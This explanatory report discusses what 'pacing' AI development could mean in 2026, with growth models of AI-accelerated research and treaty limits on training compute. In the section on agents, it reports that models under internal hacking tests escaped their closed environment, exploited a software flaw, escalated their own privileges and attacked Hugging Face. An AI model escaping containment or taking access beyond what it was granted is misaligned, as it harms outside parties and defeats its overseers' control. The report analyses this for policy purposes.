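# Pacing AI Capability Development versus Pacing Deployment and Autonomy

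## The four things a slowdown of AI could slow

Pacing artificial intelligence (AI) means deliberately keeping some part of its progress slower than it would otherwise be, without necessarily stopping it. The word caught on in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the US government to help develop the tools for doing this. "The frontier" means the most capable AI models at a given time. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowing itself had to begin.

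A slowdown of AI could apply to any of four things: the research that makes models more capable, companies' use of their own models, the release of models to the public, or the freedom and permissions that AI agents get. One of these can quite easily slow without the others. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript, notes that if developers stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people would go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. A company could also keep every new model from the public while it went on building stronger ones.

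### One model, four decisions

Capability development is the research, experiments and training that produce more capable models. A company building a new model first spends months on ideas, data and small experiments. Next is pretraining, the long and expensive run in which the model learns from an enormous amount of text, followed by more training on particular kinds of task. This work requires compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. The pace of capability development depends largely on when management starts the pretraining run and how much compute the researchers get.

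Anthropic made a decision of this kind in autumn 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour follows its developers' intentions). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that small-scale research inside the company continued during the delay. Anthropic therefore delayed one part of capability development but not another, and the January run will presumably benefit from the results of the extra weeks of experiments.

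The imagined model has now finished training. No customer has seen it, but the company's engineers can already use it on their own code and experiments. This is called internal use, which means a company using its own models, including unreleased ones, for its own work. Running a trained model, whether for a customer or for the company itself, is called inference, and it draws on the same stock of compute as training. Internal use can also start recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps more. Amodei wrote in September that this loop was starting across the industry.

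A developer sets the pace here by deciding which staff may use the new model, for which tasks and how soon. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody at the company may use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable, but security and safety researchers may use it once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe.

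Public release means making the model available to the general public, rather than only to chosen outside partners. A company can decide when and to whom to release a model largely independently of its decisions about training. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 because its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It later released Astra, although the researchers who ran the safety tests had told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) mentions paused model launches among Anthropic's voluntary measures, alongside the training delay and the 14-day wait.

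A slowdown could also apply to agents, which are systems that use a model to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. An agent's autonomy is how long and how far it works without a person directing or approving its steps. Its authority is what it is allowed to do, including the tools, credentials and budget it can use and the binding actions it can take. An agent that reads a firm's files for three days without supervision but cannot change them has a lot of autonomy and little authority. The reverse is true of an agent that can transfer money only after a clerk approves each payment. Much of an agent's authority is outside the developer's control, because the customer who installs the agent chooses which passwords to give it.

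Events do not always follow this order. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally on hacking tasks broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One of the models was still unreleased. According to OpenAI, as reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, then raised their own privileges until they reached a machine with internet access. A company can therefore run highly autonomous agents long before it releases them, and an agent may gain more access than people have granted it. Withholding Astra's successors from the public would not have prevented either problem.

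Lawmakers could also require a check at each decision. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for US legislation. Mynavi News's list of them includes a mandatory risk assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using the model internally, and when it offers the model to the public. The list contains no separate rule on the autonomy or authority of agents.

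### Rate, date and level

A slowdown can lower the rate at which any of these quantities grows, delay the date at which something happens, or cap the level the quantity may reach. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 on a capability test, the score rises by two points a month, and specialists expect serious danger at 130.

| | Score after 10 months | Score after 15 months | Reaches 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
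| No slowdown | 120 | 130 | month 15 |
| Rate: half speed | 110 | 115 | month 30 |
| Date: all work starts three months late | 114 | 124 | month 18 |
| Level: cap at 120 | 120 | 120 | not while the cap holds |

Halving the rate delays a score of 130 longer than any other option that still lets the company reach it. But two thirds of the 15 extra months come at scores below 120, where nobody in the example is very worried. The cap has no effect for ten months, then stops progress entirely, ten points short of the danger. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative policy ideas from a forecasting group, acknowledges that holding research to a constant share of compute would also gain most of its time at fairly low capability levels, although the time would be more useful later.

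A single delay is the mildest of the options in the table, and its effect can be smaller still if experiments continue during the three months, because the next training run then starts from a better place and makes up some of the lost time. A delay that recurs with every model lowers the rate of growth. If each new model takes six months and adds 12 points, a two-month wait before work on each successor stretches the cycle to eight months and cuts growth from 2 points a month to 1.5. Amodei's November essay proposes a legally required wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. This is also a recurring delay, but it should slow growth less than in the example, since human researchers and older models could work on the successor in the meantime.

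The AI Futures Project lists options of each kind. Requiring companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers would reduce the rate of research. Making them wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research would impose a lag on internal use. A fixed capability ceiling for models that do AI research would cap the level. Limits on level seem to suit autonomy best. For example, a regulator could say that no agent may work for more than an hour without a human check.

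### What different people mean by "pacing"

The open letter is ambiguous about which of these things to slow. It calls for international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Read narrowly, this covers only AI research automation, in which AI systems develop further AI systems. Human research, public releases and the spread of agents could then continue at full speed. But the letter also cites as a problem the lack of tools to pace "frontier-wide progress", which sounds like all capability development, whether by humans or AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan read the letter narrowly, as a call for the option to slow progress toward fully automated AI research.

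*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as seeking tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". It does not ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, and OpenAI's statement, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi), places the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Asking only for preparation made the letter easy to sign. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day it came out, and later 1,386, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

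The signatories' personal comments show little agreement beyond that. The web user akrolsmir (2026) saved the first 70 in *Pacing the Frontier*. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thinks the world may soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not believe the current pace is dangerous yet, but wants the option to slow down in case AI research speeds up. His colleague Grace Atwood takes slowing down to mean redirecting more of the industry's capabilities to safety research, not slowing research itself. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI worries that "we may slow access without slowing the frontier" if rules cover only public models, because such rules could push the strongest systems into private hands, beyond independent scrutiny.

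Some signed despite doubts about the whole idea. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI is not sure that automated AI research is the right thing to pace, or the only one. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing could do more harm than good without proper care, but signed because he prefers a planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis. Lauren Deason of Meta asks for much more clarity about what the phrase means. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside these companies want there to be a way to slow AI, but weak evidence for slowing any particular thing.

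Amodei's September essay is more definite: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This covers the rate of progress by both human researchers and AI. Taken alone, the sentence leaves companies free to release the models they already have, sell them more widely and give agents built on them more authority. But Amodei also writes that pacing means making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He says it does not mean halting training. A company that finished its safeguards quickly could meet these conditions for pacing without slowing much.

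By November the meaning of "pacing the frontier" had changed again. It is now the fifth of Amodei's five principles for legislation, and the speed limit on recursive self-improvement is a separate principle. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes the fifth principle as a power for regulators to block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. This is a conditional cap on the level of capability, so a company could progress as fast as it likes below the thresholds, or above them with good enough safeguards.

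The AI Futures Project, writing a week after the letter, defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. This covers a powerful model even if it never leaves the company, but not models below the chosen level or the wider use of existing ones. The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today. They acknowledge that pace is only a proxy for what they care about, the risk of catastrophe.

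The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank where Fist and Khan work, complains that "pacing" is vague. In its report, IFP proposes to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and give companies that cross a threshold incentives to move resources to spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. This definition slows AI the least, because it leaves alone all research below the thresholds and aims to speed up the use of existing models. IFP expects that capabilities might improve much faster than today under a paced regime. A policy could therefore count as pacing for IFP but not fit the plain wording of Amodei's September sentence.

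Delaying public release alone would satisfy none of these definitions. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on research inputs, such as compute or AI assistance, from a rule that labs hold back finished models for longer safety tests. It does not count such a rule as pacing, because capabilities would grow as fast as before. The AI Futures Project does list public deployments among the possible targets of a pacing policy, perhaps because customers' payments and data feed back into research, but none of its main proposals relies on limiting them. According to ChinaTalk, US regulation nonetheless seems to be heading towards release delays.

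## How AI used inside laboratories speeds up AI research

A company can delay a model's public release and still use the model for research on the next one. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and its researchers use it to write code for experiments, run them, work out why some crashed and suggest new ones. In April, one experiment reveals a training method that reaches the January model's level of capability with half the compute. The company uses the new method with the same amount of compute as before to train a stronger model, which is ready in July. Researchers can give the July model longer tasks, so the next discovery takes two months instead of three, and the following model arrives sooner too.

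Better software lets the company use the same chips to train a more capable model and to run more copies of that model at once.

IFP divides the skills a model needs for this work into software engineering and research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The evidence is clearer for engineering. On taste, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. IFP also cites a week-long Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, though two people are a very small comparison group.

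### When a speed-up feeds itself

Cunningham and colleagues start from a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

Ȧ = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a year of research cuts that compute from 900 units to 300, A has tripled. Ȧ is how much A improves per unit of time, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly discovery responds to more effort at a given moment. λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks.

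The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r. It is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all research done so far) doubles.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a company whose AI does all the research with a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives a growth rate of Ȧ/A = A^(λ − β). As A grows, this rate rises if λ is larger than β, which is equivalent to r being above 1, and falls if r is below 1.

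The difference shows up in an example where λ is 1, software efficiency doubled every 12 months before automation, and the first doubling afterwards takes 6 months. Each further doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

| Doubling after automation | Months if r = 1.5 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 0.75 |
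|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.8 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 3rd | 3.8 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 4th | 3.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| 6th | 1.9 | 6.0 | 19.0 |
| All six | 21.8 | 36.0 | 69.3 |

If r is 0.75, the boost is gone by the fourth doubling, and all six doublings together take nearly the 72 months they would have taken at the old pace. But the first three arrive in 23 months instead of 36. A boost that fades can bring a dangerous capability forward by a year if that capability comes within the first few doublings. If r is 1.5, all the doublings after the sixth, however many there are, fit into about seven more months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case, where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. No real system could do that, so at some point r would have to drop or some other input would run short.

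Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. One can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also count the compute that researchers use. They assume that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about the threshold of 1. Other estimates of algorithmic progress in their review range from 2.5-fold a year (for pretraining at frontier scale) to 10-fold a year (for everything that goes into a model). With the same growth in effort, r would be between 0.8 and 2.1.

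### Whether experiments hold the loop back

Research needs compute as well as labour, but the table accounts only for AI labour. Researchers test ideas by training models, and a million AI researchers would have to queue for the same chips as a thousand human ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, with only 10% going to final training runs.

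The dispute is mostly about how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input easily replaces another and low when each is of little use without the other. Suppose labour makes up a third of research input and experiment compute the other two thirds, and automation gives the company 100 times as much labour with the same chips. If σ is 1, research effort rises 4.6-fold. If σ is 0.5, it rises by about 49%, and adding more labour could never raise the gain above 50%. The size of the speed-up therefore depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

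Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute and long training runs would slow AI progress, but they doubt that either would stop the acceleration. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips can do more of them as the software improves. This argument is strongest if small experiments reveal what will work in large models. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues review, found some evidence against that. Algorithmic progress in pretraining was only 1.5-fold a year at small scale, against 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the best new methods work only in enormous training runs, a company with a fixed stock of chips would soon gain little from finding more of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may instead have looked for methods suited to large scale because they kept buying more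 chips. A company that could not buy more might look for different methods.

The loop can also stall because AI helps with only some parts of the work. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth, the total falls by 45%. Eliminating that process entirely would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress is fast until the part that AI hasn't improved accounts for most of the compute. They also think a narrow acceleration is plausible, with fast gains on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and slower gains elsewhere.

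Compute can also grow, because a better model brings in more money to buy chips for the next one. This economic loop is slower than the software loop, but it would loosen the compute limit over time.

### How much of the research AI already does

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. The increase is good evidence of a rapid change inside the company, but the percentage measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. Capabilities would improve no faster if Claude led a quarter of the projects at the same speed as the people it replaced.

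OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. That is the company's judgement of its own system, and its spending figures are more concrete. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. Spending measures how much AI labour OpenAI buys, but not how much research that labour produces.

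Code output has the same weakness as a measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI, calculated that if a line of code is worth as much as before, standard economic models all give a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption is a large one because models can easily write long-winded code.

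Surveys ask people how much more they get done with AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic staff using Mythos Preview reported about 4 times. By autumn, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported around 12 times, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Such a figure is hard to interpret because someone who finishes ten analyses in a day may have wanted only two of them. For this reason, METR asked separately about speed and value in its May 2026 survey. The same month, METR found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

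A controlled trial would normally settle how large the speedup is, but trials of AI tools have become difficult to run. In February 2026, METR reported that more and more developers refused to do half their tasks without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Trials therefore miss the people and tasks that gain most, while surveys probably exaggerate the gain. The upward trend in the surveys seems more reliable than any of their individual estimates.

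### Whether progress has sped up

Even if AI helps each researcher get much more done, models may not improve faster, so it is better to measure the models themselves. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, but attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Those models came from a new training method, so the acceleration is not in itself a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. According to IFP, Epoch's testing showed no recent speed-up as of August.

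Anthropic's testing did suggest a steeper trend, beginning with its Mythos models, but several things other than AI-assisted research could explain that jump. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up, or may have used an unusually large amount of training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. A company that makes that kind of leap once may not be able to repeat it every few months.

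The most detailed evidence comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the team used test results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, staff surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's own version of the ECI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, which weakens Todd's compute explanation. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which on a simple reading is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the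 cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not account for how long it has lasted.

The central figure is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Most of the tests also have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. Three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, strongly affect the trend. thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and that the rate was otherwise unchanged. This may mostly explain why Epoch's line looked steady in August while METR's looked steep in November.

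Outsiders also cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable worry, but the redactions mean that the 80% figure rests on METR's judgement. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which lends that judgement some credibility.

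Anthropic sets its own threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August risk report, it said its models had not reached this threshold. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it said the same of that model but called the assessment uncertain. A day later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, because the filing relies on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, while the card covers one existing model. Anthropic has therefore judged that a sustained doubling is close enough to act as though it had met the threshold, but it has not claimed to observe one caused by its current models.

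### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can double its pace of progress once and then stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stopped growing. They call this continued acceleration "self-sustaining acceleration". They prefer that term to "recursive self-improvement" because, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), some people use the latter for any feedback and others only for fully autonomous growth.

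Their condition extends the earlier one to a company where people still do part of the research. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

r × (% more research effort per 1% more capability) × (% more capability per 1% more algorithmic efficiency)

The calculation assumes that r is 1. If capability is measured as the exponential of the ECI score, the third number is about 6.5 in Epoch's data. The second number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one ECI point higher must raise research effort by about 15%.

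For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit from AI coding tools was still close to zero. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, the gain would be about 9% per point. The product of the three numbers would then be 0.56, a little more than half the value required for the loop. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, since the fourfold gain is self-reported. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

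The autumn survey gives some reason to think so. A doubling of research effort between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model would exceed the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. This result arguably deserves little weight, because the survey measures how productive people feel and research effort also depends on experiments, which AI does not multiply in the same way. Still, the calculation shows how quickly the September answer could go out of date. The METR note says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out, and *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

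### Where a limit could act

A regulator or a company could weaken the loop at four places in the model, one of which is the capability of the AI models that researchers may use. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as inference compute multiplied by capability to the power γ, and older studies imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. If so, a company barred from using a model five ECI points better could make up the difference by running its old model on roughly two to four and a half times as much compute. A company could readily do this, given that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This substitution must have some limit, since many copies of a weak model may still fail at a problem that a stronger one would solve.

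A limit on internal inference would close that route by restricting how much AI labour the company can run. Under the same formula, with r at 1 and γ at 0.3, the loop would sustain itself only once inference for research took slightly more than half of the company's research spending. With γ at 0.15, it would not sustain itself even if inference took all of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the current share. A cap set just below half would not necessarily be safe, however. The formula assumes that companies spend freely on whatever helps most, so it would understate how much a company held below its preferred share gains from each extra unit of inference.

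Experiment compute matters more as AI labour becomes plentiful. In the earlier example with 100 times the labour, halving experiment compute would cut research effort by 37% if σ is 1, and by half if σ is 0.5. If experiments are the bottleneck, capping their compute would slow research substantially, though the evidence on compute caps raises other problems.

The last input is the share of work that AI does without people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. As long as people must choose the experiments or approve the results, their time limits the pace of research, and the more they have to check, the tighter that limit is. A company that removes those checks could speed up its research with the same model and chips.

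## Limits on training runs and research computing power

A government that wanted to slow capability development could order a pause on new training runs. It could instead cap the compute used in any single run, or the total compute a company uses for research, including experiments. Treaty drafts mostly cap single runs, partly because training compute is easy to count.

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one basic calculation on a chip. A standard approximation of a run's total is six times the number of weights in the model times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it reads. A model with 100 billion weights that reads 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 operations. The developer knows both numbers before the run starts, so a regulator could refuse permission in advance instead of judging a finished model.

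### A treaty that caps single runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty built around such a cap. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, and want nobody to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also ban post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 operations. People could keep using existing models.

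Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would finish a run of 10^22 operations in two weeks but would need four years for 10^24. A hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore train small models unnoticed, but would probably be too slow to train one large enough to be banned.

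DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models from 2025 that anyone can download, took about four and five times as much compute, respectively, as the treaty's cap would allow. xAI's Grok 4 used around 10^26 operations for post-training alone, according to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). The treaty would therefore stop the leading companies from training any new frontier models, potentially for decades, as Scher and colleagues intend. They set the cap low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. If such a model already existed, governments would also have to control inference, which would require much more intrusive monitoring.

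Other proposals set very different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which ban training above specific thresholds, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Earlier proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) go as low as 10^21. This millionfold range suggests that compute is a poor guide to where danger begins, even if it is a good way to identify the largest projects. Existing laws impose milder restrictions above their thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 operations but does not ban training them.

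Two of the drafts also cap how fast a developer may compute. One sets the limit at 10^20 operations a second, so a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 116 days. The other sets it at 10^19, so the same run would take more than three years. A speed cap gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden run and stop it.

Under a fixed compute cap, capability would still rise as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate that Scher and colleagues also use, a run of 10^24 operations in four years would match one of about 8 × 10^25 today. To keep capability level, the coalition would have to cut its cap by two thirds every year, taking it from 10^24 to 10^22 in a little over four years. Eventually it would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Efficiency can also jump suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself produced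 a gain equal to about two years of average progress.

For this reason the treaty would also restrict algorithmic research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would check that monitored training runs use only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

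Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is less optimistic about policing research in a rival country. He thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody is doing banned research would itself be frightening. He calculates that if the leader paused and algorithms kept improving at the usual rate, a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. He still expects that a large coalition could prevent catastrophic AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, especially if the limits tightened over time.

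### What a cap on single runs leaves out

Like OpenAI, at least two other AI companies have used only a small part of their research compute for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclose their spending. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These percentages measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations is probably somewhat higher.

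A company that hits the cap can therefore continue nearly all of its research. It might do more, because it can use the chips it had reserved for a larger final run for experiments, and any better algorithm it finds makes the permitted run more capable.

Inference offers another way around the cap. Reasoning models do better on many problems if they use more compute on each answer. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. A developer could stay under the cap and make up the missing capability after training, at least for a few important tasks.

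As a fellow in MIRI's governance programme, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70% on a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens of output, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,000. He estimates that cutting training tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, although those two token counts imply only 14 times as much. Both ratios are close to the one in Ord's example, but he and Ord differ on how far a developer can take this substitution. In his data, performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference. A tenfold saving in training therefore looks feasible, but a thousandfold saving looks out of reach for now. But the point at which performance levels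 off has been moving up on several tests, and he did not test generating many answers and keeping the best.

The results of inference can also be used for training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its neural network could suggest a move without looking ahead, but it played much better when combined with a search program that ran it thousands of times per move to look ahead. DeepMind trained the network to imitate the moves chosen with search, then repeated the process with the improved network. Within 36 hours the system was stronger than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network played at a professional level without any search.

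A company could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, then training it to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. Ord calls this a plausible path to much faster progress but is unsure whether it would work, because the gains might level off quickly or be limited to fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. As of October 2025, he had not seen a lab succeed with it for language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place. He estimates that the cost of running a fixed set of tests falls about 73-fold a year, though his other methods give estimates from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Public data cannot show whether any company is already improving its models by repeating this process.

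A treaty could count the inference that produces training data towards the cap. Ord notes that such inference already counts as training compute under the EU's AI Act. But Scher and colleagues want inspectors to begin by distinguishing inference on existing models, which is allowed, from the training of new ones. When a model generates solutions to mathematics problems, the activity on the chips would probably look much the same whether the solutions were for a customer or for training the model's successor.

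### Capping all research compute

A cap on total research compute would cover experiments and the generation of training data as well as final training runs. Its effect depends on how much compute people need to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it uses the original paper to estimate the total number of operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

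Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI treaty, then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on the total operations a researcher could use, and which under a cap on the hardware a researcher could own. About half would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100s. The original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight older chips, so it would have been within both caps.

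A cap on operations and a cap on hardware stop different work. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations because they made existing calculations more efficient without changing the result, so researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used negligible operations but hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so only the hardware cap would have blocked it.

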